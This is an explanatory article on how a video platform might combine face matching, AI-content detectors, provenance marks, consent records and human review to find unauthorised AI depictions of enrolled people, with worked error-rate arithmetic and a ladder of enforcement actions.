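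Delaying an upgrade to avoid this work can leave a less accurate and more biased system in use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased.

A platform can switch to new matching software safely by running the old and new versions on the same uploads for a few weeks, acting only on the old version's flags. Staff then set the new threshold to produce the same number of false matches as before and check that the new version misses fewer fakes. The platform also has to rebuild every template, because templates from different networks aren't comparable.

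Similarity scores shift with picture quality, so a change in the uploads can make a threshold wrong even when the gallery and software stay the same. New compression settings or a new AI video generator could cause this, so the platform should repeat the million-face sample on a schedule as well as after changes it makes itself.

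## Checking that the depiction is AI-made and not permitted

Raising the threshold does little to reduce flags on genuine footage of enrolled people, which YouTube also warns its users to expect. At an FMR of 1 in a billion, such footage accounts for 47,500 of the invented platform's 59,350 daily flags. To find the 1,900 AI depictions among all those flags, the platform needs evidence about how each video was made, and then about whether anyone permitted the depiction.

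### Adding an AI-content detector

An AI-content detector gives each video a score, and the platform sets a threshold for that score as it does for face matching. Some detectors measure fine pixel patterns that generators leave behind, and others measure how a scene changes from frame to frame. A newer kind uses a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to assess whether the scene looks real.

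Suppose the platform runs a detector on every face match, and that it catches 90% of AI material and wrongly flags 5% of real material. If all the flagged strangers are real people on camera, the list shrinks like this:

| Whose face it is | Flags from face matching | Flags left after the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI depiction of an enrolled person | 1,900 | 1,710 |
| Real footage of an enrolled person | 47,500 | 2,375 |
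| A stranger | 9,950 | about 500 |
| Total | 59,350 | about 4,585 |
| Precision | 3% | 37% |

The detector removes more than nine-tenths of the flags but misses another 190 fakes. Most of the remaining flags are wrong because the face matcher passes the detector about 30 real videos for every AI depiction. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 1 real video in 300 while still catching 90% of the fakes.

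The result is worse if some strangers' faces are AI-made, as invented characters and other people's avatars are. If a tenth are, the detector keeps about 895 of those 995 faces and about 450 of the other 8,955. Wrong-person flags rise to about 1,340 and precision falls to about 32%. Even a perfect detector would keep all 995, because AI did make them, and precision could not rise above 66%. Only a stricter face match, or evidence about where the character came from, would remove them.

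### Detectors on compressed video

Published detectors perform far worse than 90% and 5% on the kind of video that platforms receive. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-made. The fakes came from recent video generators and from tools that replace the person in a scene, relight it or extend it. To imitate reposting, the researchers compressed each clip between 1 and 20 times with settings measured on six services, including Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp. When each detector was set to flag 1% of real clips, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

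The developers' own settings give very different results. The table shows the results of applying three of the detectors to the invented platform's flags, again assuming that every stranger is a real person on camera.

| Detector | AI material caught | Real material flagged | AI depictions kept | Wrong flags kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 90% | 5% | 1,710 | 2,870 | 37% |
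| D3 (motion between frames) | 74% | 44% | 1,400 | 25,200 | 5% |
| Skyra-RL (vision-language model) | 28% | 2.5% | 520 | 1,440 | 27% |
| WaveRep (pixel patterns) | 12% | 0.5% | 230 | 290 | 44% |

WaveRep has the highest precision in the table but misses 88% of the fakes, so a platform that relied on it would leave those online. Its precision is also uncertain, because the margin of error on its false alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 0.8%, which would put precision between 33% and 66%.

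Compression explains much of WaveRep's weakness. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaveRep's AUC was 0.93 on the clips before compression and close to 0.5 after five rounds, because compression erases the fine detail WaveRep measures. D3's AUC stayed at about 0.69 throughout. Skyra-RL's AUC had already fallen from 0.74 on an older benchmark to 0.63 on the new clips before compression.

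A platform might do better than these figures suggest. In the test, 60% of the clips had been compressed at least five times, whereas a fake that its maker uploads directly may have been compressed once or not at all. The test also included only detectors whose code is public, and a large platform can train a detector on its own uploads.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on clips closer to what a likeness search would find, each showing one person speaking for five seconds in a home video, an official statement or a studio interview. The test used 271 real clips and 2,420 from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors' equal error rates, measured at the setting where a detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags real clips, ranged from 36% to 56%. The same detectors had equal error rates of 12% to 32% on an earlier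 collection, mostly of face swaps and animated faces.

All nine detectors were trained on face manipulations published in 2019. Retraining the best one on clips from a newer open-source generator raised its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 from 0.77 to 0.96. Its AUC stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0 and fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on one kind of clip from LTX 2.3. A platform would therefore have to retest its detector whenever a popular new generator appeared.

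Volunteers in the same study did little better, recognising 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. When LTX 2.3 generated a clip from a frame of a real video, the volunteers called it fake only 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake (24.0%). An impersonator can generate a clip from a photograph of an enrolled person in the same way.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. AI models fine-tuned as detectors caught 46.0% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media. Seven traditional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public test collections, but their average AUCs across the generators in this test were only 0.44 to 0.57, close to chance.

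Paying for a detector helps somewhat. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested commercial tools and general AI models on 173 political videos from social media in September 2025. The published accuracy and missed-fake rates imply that 141 videos were fake and 32 were real. AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes, but it must have flagged 19 of the 32 real videos. Hive Moderation flagged only about 3 real videos but missed 66% of the fakes. The paper's text describes that 66% as the share of real videos called fake, but this is inconsistent with the tool's published accuracy, which fits only if 66% is the share of fakes missed. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 37% of the fakes and flagged about 2 real videos. With only 32 real videos, these false alarm rates are rough.

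The tools did better on still images. Reality Defender missed 5.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 4 of 32 real pictures, error rates close to those of the invented detector. Newer versions of the tools may have improved since then, but the generators have improved too.

### False alarms depend on whose videos they are

A detector that flags 5% of real videos in a test may flag far more on a platform. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, point out that benchmarks usually take their real clips from only one or two collections, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. In one benchmark, a count based on how the video file stored its frames separated real from AI-made clips with an AUC of 0.999, without looking at the picture.

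The researchers set the thresholds of four detection methods so that each flagged 5% of the real clips in the benchmark used for training. Each then flagged at least 15% of the real videos in another collection, and in the worst case 100%. A false alarm rate of 15% would cut precision on the invented platform from 37% to about 17%. Resetting the thresholds on real videos from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer fakes. A platform could reset its threshold using videos that enrolled people have confirmed as genuine. It would have to do so again when upload formats change, because a different codec or frame rate alone moved some false alarm rates by tens of percentage points.

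Ordinary phones cause false alarms too. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on real videos with common camera faults, such as autofocus that drifts in and out and noise from poor light. The detector D3 flagged these videos as AI-made 39 percentage points more often than other real videos, and two other detectors flagged them about 20 points more often.

That matters for the cook who resembles an enrolled person and appears in a video every day. If the detector's mistakes were random, a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 18 of her videos a year. But she probably films with the same phone in the same kitchen each time. If the phone's autofocus triggers the detector, the second check will fail along with the first, and she will be flagged nearly every day.

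Some groups may also face more of these errors than others. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Trinh and Liu, who found sizeable gaps in error rates between racial groups in three popular detectors and noted that the training sets were overwhelmingly white faces. The gaps are smaller in *BabelFake* (2026), a benchmark of fake videos in many languages. Most are under 4 points of AUC on a 100-point scale, and the largest is between 81.1 for white people and 74.7 for everyone else.

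A platform needs to know how often a detector wrongly flags each group's real videos, which an AUC gap doesn't show. Differences between groups in matching and detection multiply. In the earlier example, strangers from group A were 2.5 times as likely as those from group B to match an enrolled person. If the detector also flagged 7.5% of A's real videos and 5% of B's, strangers from A would be 3.75 times as likely to be on the final list.

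### Provenance marks and uploaders' labels

A company that makes an AI generator can mark its output so that platforms don't have to guess whether it is AI-made. OpenAI put visible and invisible signals in every Sora video until it closed the app in April 2026. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also describes a signed record inside each file, in the industry format C2PA, and internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. A valid mark of this kind is much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score.

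The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a video is real. Liu and colleagues deleted the metadata from all 10,000 of their files as a routine step in preparing them. Shykula and colleagues obtained clips from four commercial generators through a reseller and made sure that none carried a visible watermark. Anyone who runs an open-source generator can leave marks out. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes could mislead people into trusting unmarked material.

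Suppose that 60% of the AI depictions on the invented platform carry a mark its software can read, and that no real video does. The marks identify 1,140 of the 1,900 depictions almost for certain. The other 760 make up only 1.3% of the 58,210 unmarked flags, and the assumed detector finds 684 of them. The platform now finds 1,824 depictions instead of 1,710, but precision hardly changes, at 39%. The larger benefit is that staff can handle the marked videos separately from the unmarked ones the detector picks out, of which only about one in five is an AI depiction.

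Liu and colleagues suggest a mark that would be harder to remove. The generator would need this signature to produce a coherent picture, so stripping it out would ruin the video. It would work only for generators whose makers adopted it.

An uploader's statement that a video is AI-made is also good evidence, because few people have a reason to put that label on real footage, but somebody who wants to deceive viewers will leave it off. The enrolled person, on the other hand, may claim that real footage is AI-made. Lin and colleagues' collection includes genuine pictures that somebody had alleged were deepfakes, and a politician caught on camera has an obvious reason to make that claim.

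None of this evidence shows whose face is in the video, so it wouldn't settle a case like the plumber's avatar. A mark also may not show how much of a video AI changed. Using AI to brighten a real interview with a singer alters the video, but probably not in the way a rule against AI depictions is meant to stop.

### Records of consent

A platform can check consent more easily if the depicted person has recorded it in advance. Sora's "characters" feature let people decide who could use their appearance and voice, withdraw permission at any time, and see every video that included them, even other users' drafts. For videos that started from a photograph of somebody else, OpenAI required only that the uploader attest to having consent. Permission from the person depicted is much better evidence than an uploader's promise, because somebody making a malicious fake can make the same promise.

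The invented platform could let enrolled people list accounts that may use their likeness, such as a record label or a film studio, and keep matches from those accounts out of the review list. That would deal with routine licensed uses, but the platform couldn't tell from the list whether a particular video stays within the licence. For example, a singer's permission for her label to dub a promotional clip into Portuguese doesn't cover a video of her endorsing a political party. The list will also be out of date whenever an agent signs a contract and forgets to add the new account. The singer may then ask the platform to remove a video that her agent approved. At YouTube she could retract the request through a link in the confirmation email.

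### Which check should come first

The order of the face matcher and the AI-content detector doesn't change the final list, because a video has to pass both thresholds either way. It does affect privacy and the amount of computation. If the invented platform matches faces first, it runs the detector on only 59,350 faces a day. If it runs the detector first, it has to examine all 10 million, but it then searches only about 500,000 of them against the gallery, so 9.5 million faces never go through a biometric search. AI depictions of enrolled people make up about 1 in 280 of the 500,000 faces searched, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all uploads.

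With the detectors in the published tests, the platform would do better to match faces first and then sort the flags by the detector's score. If it ran the detector first, it would lose most of the fakes before the face search began, while sorting would only move them lower in the list.

Searching only material that already looks suspicious for some other reason can work much better. Suppose scam filters pick out advertisements containing 20,000 faces a day, and 1,000 of those faces belong to enrolled people. At an FMR of 1 in a billion, the search would return about 950 correct matches and 19 false ones, so 98% of the matches would be correct. Most of the 9,950 strangers flagged in a search of all uploads would no longer be flagged, because their videos would never be searched.

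Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses face matching in this way against "celeb bait", scams that use a famous person's image. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), software checks every advertisement against Meta's rules. If it flags an advertisement as a suspected scam that uses the image of a public figure at risk, it tries to compare the faces in the advertisement with that person's profile pictures. Meta blocks the advertisement only if the face matches and it decides that the advertisement is a scam. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* adds that a person reviews the images in some cases.

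The last check is necessary because celebrities also appear in many honest advertisements, as Meta (2026) acknowledges. If the filters wrongly flag a perfume advertisement featuring a real actress, a face match will only confirm that she is in it. Meta doesn't need to check whether AI made the picture, because a scam that uses a genuine photograph breaks the same rule. A platform that enforces a rule against AI depictions as such has to make this check, which is the least reliable one.

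The search also covers fewer bystanders. Meta says in *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* that it limits the number of images it searches and deletes the templates of other people's faces after the comparison.

Meta has given no false match rate and no count of honest advertisements blocked by mistake. It says expanding face recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it could detect and remove in testing, but this does not show how many removals were wrong. User reports of such scams, as a share of advertisement views, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. The fall followed several measures, so face matching may account for only part of it. By February 2026 the programme covered more than 500,000 public figures.

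A search limited to suspicious material also misses whatever the first filter doesn't flag. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam advertisements. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), refers to millions of such advertisements and billions of views in the EU. The Commission also criticised Meta for not properly assessing tactics such as AI-made impersonations of public figures. Meta can still contest the finding, which covers scam advertisements in general and doesn't measure face matching, but it suggests that many scams get past the filters that decide what Meta searches.

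### Questions that software can't settle

Even a perfect list of AI depictions would include videos that break no rule. If half of the 1,710 depictions that remain after the detector is applied were licensed, satirical or otherwise allowed, only about 855 of the 4,585 flags, or 19%, would be violations. The true share may well be lower, because creators on YouTube have found most of their matches harmless.

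Consent depends on facts outside the file. Software can look up a recorded permission, but it can't find an agreement that nobody recorded. If the parties disagree about what a permission covers, somebody has to read the contract.

Whether a video counts as permitted parody depends on how viewers understand it and how much mockery the platform has decided to protect. An AI model might often recognise a joke from the title, the captions and the rest of the channel, so it could sort videos for reviewers. But if a senator says a sketch misleads voters and its maker says nobody could take it seriously, the platform has to decide whose argument is better under its rules.

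Lin and colleagues mention a news example of the same problem, a real newscast that shows a deepfake while reporting on it. If the deepfake showed a politician, the face matcher would correctly identify them, the detector might correctly flag the clip as AI-made, and a provenance mark, if it survived, would confirm that. The politician would not have agreed to the original fake. This evidence would be the same for the broadcaster's report and for the fake it exposed, and only a reviewer who watched the whole programme would be likely to tell why the clip was there.

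## Human review of face matches

YouTube leaves the decision about each face match to people, and the Home Office defended its police search by saying that trained staff check every result. Both safeguards depend on people noticing when the software matches the wrong face. In experiments people notice most of these errors, but the task is harder than telling two ordinary strangers apart, because the software flags only the strangers who look most like the enrolled person.

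### Line-ups built from a face search

Police in the United States sometimes search a gallery for a face from a security camera and put the top result in a photo line-up. The other five pictures, called fillers, show people the police know to be innocent. A witness then picks somebody or says that the culprit isn't there, and several wrongful arrests have begun this way. Argueta and colleagues found that the highest score for a wrong match rises with the size of the gallery. They also tested whether a larger gallery makes a witness more likely to pick the wrong person.

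The researchers recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. To learn a man's face, each student sorted eight photographs into two piles, four of him and four of other men, and could not continue until the piles were right. After a one-minute break, the student looked at a line-up of six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man. Some line-ups included a different photograph of him. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the wrong man who scored highest in a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs, and kept the other five photographs the same.

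| Sixth photograph | Chose that photograph | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Average confidence when choosing somebody (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Closest wrong man from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Closest wrong man from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Closest wrong man from about 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Students chose the lookalikes from the two smaller galleries hardly more often than the fillers, who each drew 6% or 7% of choices on average. They chose the lookalike from the largest gallery in 20.2% of line-ups, more than twice as often as the average filler beside him. They chose somebody in 62.5% of those line-ups, not much less than the 69.6% when the right man was there. The 20.2% comes from only 21 wrong choices in 104 trials, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the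 largest and smallest galleries only about once in 250 tries.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for that is weaker. Confidence was higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 tries. The gap between the largest and smallest galleries could easily be chance, which would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The ratings also include students who chose a filler, who made up two-thirds of those who chose somebody in the largest-gallery line-ups.

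Reviewers make more wrong choices as the gallery grows because the search returns whichever stranger scores highest. If people and software agree even partly about who looks alike, that stranger will tend to be the one most likely to fool a person. The reviewer's errors are therefore not independent of the software's. A reviewer who mistakes 2% of randomly chosen strangers for the enrolled person will mistake far more than 2% of the strangers the software flags.

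The exact percentages don't carry over to a platform. The students worked from memory, while a platform's reviewer can compare two pictures side by side, which should be easier. But the invented platform's gallery is about 40 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, and only about 1 stranger in 1,000 scores high enough to reach a reviewer, so those strangers should be more convincing than the ones the students saw. The researchers also couldn't check whether students did better with faces of their own race, because all eight men the students had to learn were African American and they didn't record the students' race.

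### Comparing two pictures side by side

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on the software's mistakes in a task that did not rely on memory. They used four commercial algorithms to compare photographs of about 2,000 people, sorted the pairs of different people into three bands by the strictest threshold at which they would still match, and took the highest-scoring pairs from each band. Each of 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison judged nine pairs showing different people and three showing the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and could answer "I am not sure".

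| Threshold band (FMR) | Different people judged to be the same |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

Even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches. They would probably catch fewer on the invented platform, whose threshold is a thousand times stricter than the top of the last band. Edakoth and colleagues expect performance to keep falling at stricter thresholds. Their study also used only well-lit frontal portraits.

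Lowering the threshold to give reviewers easier cases would let more false matches through. For the same number of comparisons, the strictest band contains a hundredth as many false matches as the most lenient one. The volunteers accepted false matches in the strictest band 2.5 times as often, so about one-fortieth as many would get past both checks.

Reviewers also reject correct matches. The volunteers confirmed only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, counting "not sure" as a rejection. On the invented platform, the AI-content detector leaves 500 strangers and 1,710 AI depictions of enrolled people on the list each day. Reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would clear about 395 of the strangers and wrongly reject about 560 of the depictions. Real losses should be smaller, because the researchers deliberately used the true pairs with the lowest scores, but reviewers who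 reject matches too readily still let fakes through.

The choice of software also affects how many false matches reviewers accept. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from the best of the four algorithms and about 29% from the worst, although all four were similarly accurate by the usual measures. Before buying an algorithm, a platform could test how often its reviewers accept a sample of each candidate's false matches.

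### Do professionals do better?

Reviewing faces for a living doesn't by itself seem to make people much more accurate. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people a passport applicant's photograph and the eight most similar faces that software had found among more than a million Australian passports. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. With 18 seconds for each list, untrained people answered 47.6% correctly. Passport staff who used the software every day got 48.1%, and those with more years in the job did no better.

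Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day on detailed facial comparison, scored 69.1%. They missed the applicant's older photograph as often as everyone else but chose wrong faces much less often, which is the skill a platform needs to catch false matches. The study can't show whether training made them better or whether good matchers had stayed in the job. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) also reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people at matching a masked face to an unmasked one.

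The software in the 2015 study is long out of date, and newer software has made the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Eden Clothier and others, which found that the wrong faces on a newer algorithm's lists were easier to mistake for the right one. People using the newer lists picked the right person less often when he was listed, and more often picked someone else when he wasn't. A system with better software can still make fewer mistakes overall, because it sends fewer wrong faces to review, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

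Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms, fewer correct choices and less confidence than shorter lists, among both experienced reviewers and beginners. People who found the right face usually did so quickly, and those who didn't tended to guess. A platform can avoid this problem by showing reviewers one face and one enrolled person at a time.

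### Where people beat software, and where they don't

Parde and colleagues note that people are far more accurate in face-matching tests when they know somebody in the pictures, whereas a network treats every face as unfamiliar. With strangers, the average person gets 10% to 30% of judgements wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, and some people barely do better than guessing. A devoted fan might quickly dismiss a film star's lookalike, but a platform's staff would not know an enrolled schoolteacher's face well enough to do the same.

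People can also use details that the software may ignore, such as a scar or a tattoo. In a 2011 experiment that Parde and colleagues describe, people judged whether two pictures showed one person or a pair of identical twins. They were right about 93% of the time with unlimited viewing time and 79% of the time with two seconds. They did better when the twins had facial marks, and only one of the programs tested came close to their accuracy. Software has since improved enough to beat most people at this task, at least on pictures cropped to the inner face.

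A facial difference that would rule out a match between two real photographs is weaker evidence against a deepfake. If the enrolled actress has a mole on her cheek and the woman in a cooking video doesn't, the video is probably not real footage of the actress, but an AI generator might have left the mole out. A scar that also appears in six years of the woman's earlier videos would be better evidence that she is a different person.

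People can easily spot some of the software's other mistakes. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* points out that a reviewer can tell at once that a mask is hiding part of a face, which may be why the software missed a match. But a platform's reviewers never see these missed matches.

Reviewers also make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting pairs of different people over a single long session, and others in which time pressure reduced accuracy. Mismatches are also easier to miss when they are rare. White and colleagues mention a study in which people were worse at noticing them when they made up only 10% of the pairs. On the invented platform, strangers make up about 11% of the flags left after the detector, so reviewers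 would spend most of the day confirming that the software had found the right person. Face recognition software may help reviewers catch rare mismatches, as Mueller (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, but it can also bias them.

Many studies have found that people are worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own. If reviewers are mostly from one group, their errors could add to the software's higher false match rate for other groups. But in the Australian passport study, people did slightly better on non-Caucasian faces, perhaps because fewer non-Caucasian people held passports, so the software found less convincing lookalikes for them.

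### The enrolled person and the platform's staff

At YouTube, the enrolled person reviews a match first. If the system matches an actress to a cook who looks like her, she knows her own face well and will probably notice that the cook has a different chin or a gap between her teeth. But remembering that she didn't film the video doesn't help her tell the cook from a deepfake, because she wouldn't have filmed either one. She enrolled because she expected fakes, so she may mistake the cook for a poor imitation of her.

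She also has little reason to give the uploader the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly removing a cook's video hardly affects her, while leaving a fake online could do her serious harm. A manager or editor who makes the request for her may know her face less well than she does.

YouTube's staff have no stake in the removal, but unless the enrolled person is famous, they are looking at a stranger. The still from the person's selfie video is meant to let staff "easily identify" them, but the experiments with unfamiliar faces suggest that one picture won't make this easy. The software has already reported a match and the enrolled person has confirmed it, and the reviewer presumably knows both. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found that seeing an earlier decision about a pair of faces shifted people's judgements by a full step along the response scale, but made them no better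 at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

People do not reliably correct face-matching software when they can see its answer. In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (2022), seeing the software's decisions made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the software alone. People often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

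The two stages of review can still remove most false matches if enrolled people check carefully. Suppose enrolled people review the 500 strangers on the invented platform's daily list, recognise 90% of them as somebody else and ask to remove the other 50. If staff wrongly accept 21% of these requests, as the volunteers did, they approve about 10 a day. If enrolled people or their agents ask to remove everything on the list, staff wrongly approve about 105. Staff would probably accept more than 21% of the 50, because a stranger who can fool the enrolled person must be an especially close lookalike.

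### Better conditions for reviewers

A platform should hide the similarity score, the software's decision and the enrolled person's claim until the reviewer has recorded an opinion about the face. The evidence on scores alone is mixed. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), 180 people looked for a face in lists of 50 that imitated the Italian police's search system. Showing similarity percentages made no significant difference overall. But among people who saw the faces one at a time, wrong choices from lists without the right face rose from 24% with no percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when the researchers also told people to ignore them. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and the pattern was not statistically significant. Hiding a score has almost no downside, so even weak evidence justifies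 it, and asking reviewers to ignore a visible score looks like a poor substitute.

Even when the score is hidden, reviewers who see only flagged pairs know that the software matched every one. The platform can mix in false matches it has already confirmed, since pairs of random strangers would be too easy to tell apart. This would make false matches less rare in the queue and let the platform measure how many each reviewer wrongly accepts.

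Reviewers should see more than one still. Parde and colleagues found that the chance of a person rating two pictures of the same face as more alike than pictures of two different people was about 97% when both pictures were frontal and 87% when one was a side view. The platform should therefore pick video frames that show the face at the same angle as the enrolled person's pictures. It should also include pictures of her with different hairstyles, because the students in the line-up experiment sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man whose hair had changed. Extra pictures may help reviewers recognise the enrolled person more than they help them reject a lookalike, so reviewers should also see some of the uploader's older videos.

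A reviewer's "cannot tell" answer is useful only if the platform handles it separately from a match or a rejection. Counting it as a match risks enforcing the rules against a stranger who only resembles the person, and counting it as a rejection leaves some fakes online. The platform should send the case to a specialist examiner or request the original recording.

The platform should choose its reviewers by testing them on its own false matches rather than by experience. In the 2015 study, individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, so selection could make a large difference at little expense. Shorter sessions and no hourly quota would reduce errors from fatigue and haste.

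A second reviewer helps less than it might seem, because different people make mistakes on the same faces. If two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 4%. But if half of the false matches are easy cases that 2% of reviewers accept, and the other half are close lookalikes that 40% accept, the average is still 21%, but both reviewers will accept about 8%. Requiring two people to agree would also reject more true matches, so when they disagree, the case should go to an examiner.

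## What evidence should justify each action

A platform should require stronger evidence for an action when a mistake would do more damage or be harder to undo. If a reviewer decides that a face is "probably" the enrolled person's, that is enough to tell her about the video, but not enough to delete it. If the platform tells her about a stranger's video by mistake, she loses a minute. If it deletes the video by mistake, the uploader loses that day's audience. If it gives the uploader's name and address to somebody who thinks the uploader is a forger, nobody can take the information back.

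Odds make this rule precise. Odds of 20 to 1 mean that the platform is right 20 times for each time it is wrong. Let p be the chance that a video breaks the rule, H the harm of acting against a legitimate video, and M the harm of leaving a real violation alone. Acting does an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and doing nothing does p × M, so acting is better when

p / (1 − p) > H / M

The left side is the odds of a violation. If the invented platform's managers think removing a legitimate video is 20 times as bad as leaving up an unauthorised AI clip of a footballer juggling oranges, they should want odds above 20 to 1 before removing such a clip. M is much larger for an AI-made sexual video of a schoolteacher. If leaving it up is five times as bad as removing a legitimate video, odds above 1 to 5 are enough.

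### A ladder of actions

The odds in this table are examples for ordinary, non-sexual videos, and managers would have to choose their own.

| Action | What a mistake does | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice to the enrolled person | She watches a stranger's public video | A face match |
| Question to the uploader | An honest uploader has to answer a suspicion | A face match and one sign of AI use |
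| "Made with AI" label | Viewers disbelieve real footage | Odds of 10 to 1 that AI made it, whoever it shows |
| Reduced reach | The video loses its first viewers | Odds of 10 to 1 that it is an AI depiction of her, and a time limit |
| Removal | The video is offline until somebody reverses the decision | Odds of 20 to 1, and a person's finding on consent and exemptions |
| Blocking of copies | The mistake repeats with every new upload | A confirmed removal that the uploader has had time to answer |
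| Account penalty | The uploader loses unrelated videos and income | Several separate confirmed violations, and signs of intent |
| Disclosure of the uploader's identity | Nobody can undo it | A judge's order, after the uploader has had a chance to object |

YouTube's system only lists possible matches until somebody files a request or a claim, so it can tolerate a list full of reposts and strangers. Asking the uploader about a match does little more harm if the match is false, and it is the only action that produces new evidence, because an honest uploader may send back the original recording or a signed release. A failure to reply is weak evidence of a violation. If 70% of people who post fakes ignore the question and 40% of honest uploaders do too, no reply multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1.75.

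Unlike the other actions, a label depends on only one of the four questions, whether AI made the content. To label the AI-made detective in a crime series, the platform doesn't need to know whether he looks like the film actor. A provenance mark would be enough by itself. But a wrong label can do real damage. If a detector mistakes genuine footage of a politician taking an envelope for AI, he can use the label to claim that the footage is fake.

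Platforms should tell uploaders when they reduce a video's reach. Uploaders seldom notice it, so few complain, which makes it a tempting measure. The reduction should also expire, say after two days, unless a reviewer has reached a decision. Restoring a video to recommendations does not recover the viewers it would have had in its first hours.

A count of flags isn't enough evidence to penalize an account. The cook who resembles an enrolled person could get 365 flags a year, all because of one resemblance. Staff should count separate decisions about separate videos and ask whether the uploader meant to deceive anyone. Uploading a scam advertisement three times under three false names is strong evidence of intent to deceive, but posting three videos from a kitchen is no evidence of it.

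### How clues combine

A platform combines clues by multiplying its existing odds that a suspicion is right by each new clue's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the suspicion is right than when it is wrong.

On the invented platform, a face match alone leaves 1,900 AI depictions of enrolled people and 9,950 videos of strangers, so the odds that a match is an AI depiction rather than a wrong person are about 0.19 to 1. Suppose the title names the enrolled person in 60% of the AI depictions but only 0.1% of the strangers' videos. The likelihood ratio is then 600, and multiplying the odds by it gives about 115 to 1. Requiring both a face match and a matching title would leave 1,140 AI depictions and about 10 videos of strangers.

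These odds leave out the 47,500 flags for real footage. Fans who repost an interview also put the singer's name in the title, so the name is almost useless for telling AI depictions from real clips. The next table assumes that real clips also name her 60% of the time. It then adds the detector assumed earlier, which catches 90% of AI material and flags 5% of real material, followed by the enrolled singer's statement that she never filmed the video. The table assumes she says this about 95% of the AI depictions and, because she has forgotten or is lying, about 2% of the real clips.

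| Evidence so far | AI depictions | Real footage | Strangers | Odds of an AI depiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 1,900 | 47,500 | 9,950 | 1 to 30 |
| Title names her | 1,140 | 28,500 | 10 | 1 to 25 |
| Detector flags it | 1,026 | 1,425 | fewer than 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| She says she never filmed it | 975 | 29 | fewer than 1 | 34 to 1 |

The title rules out nearly all the videos of strangers, and the other two clues rule out nearly all the real footage. At 34 to 1, the platform can be fairly sure that it has an AI depiction of the right person, but not that the video breaks the rules. If a fifth of the 975 correct matches are satire, news or something else the rules allow, 780 matches are violations and 224 are not. The odds then fall to about 3.5 to 1, well short of the 20 to 1 needed for removal, so somebody has to watch the video before the platform removes it.

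Each step in the chain also loses some fakes. Only 975 of the day's 2,000 reach the last row, and a platform with one of the weaker published detectors would lose far more. Videos that fail a test should therefore still get a milder action instead of none. If the title doesn't name the enrolled person, the odds that the video shows that person rather than a stranger fall from 0.19:1 to about 0.08:1. Those odds are low, but easily enough to justify a private notice.

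### Clues that count the same thing twice

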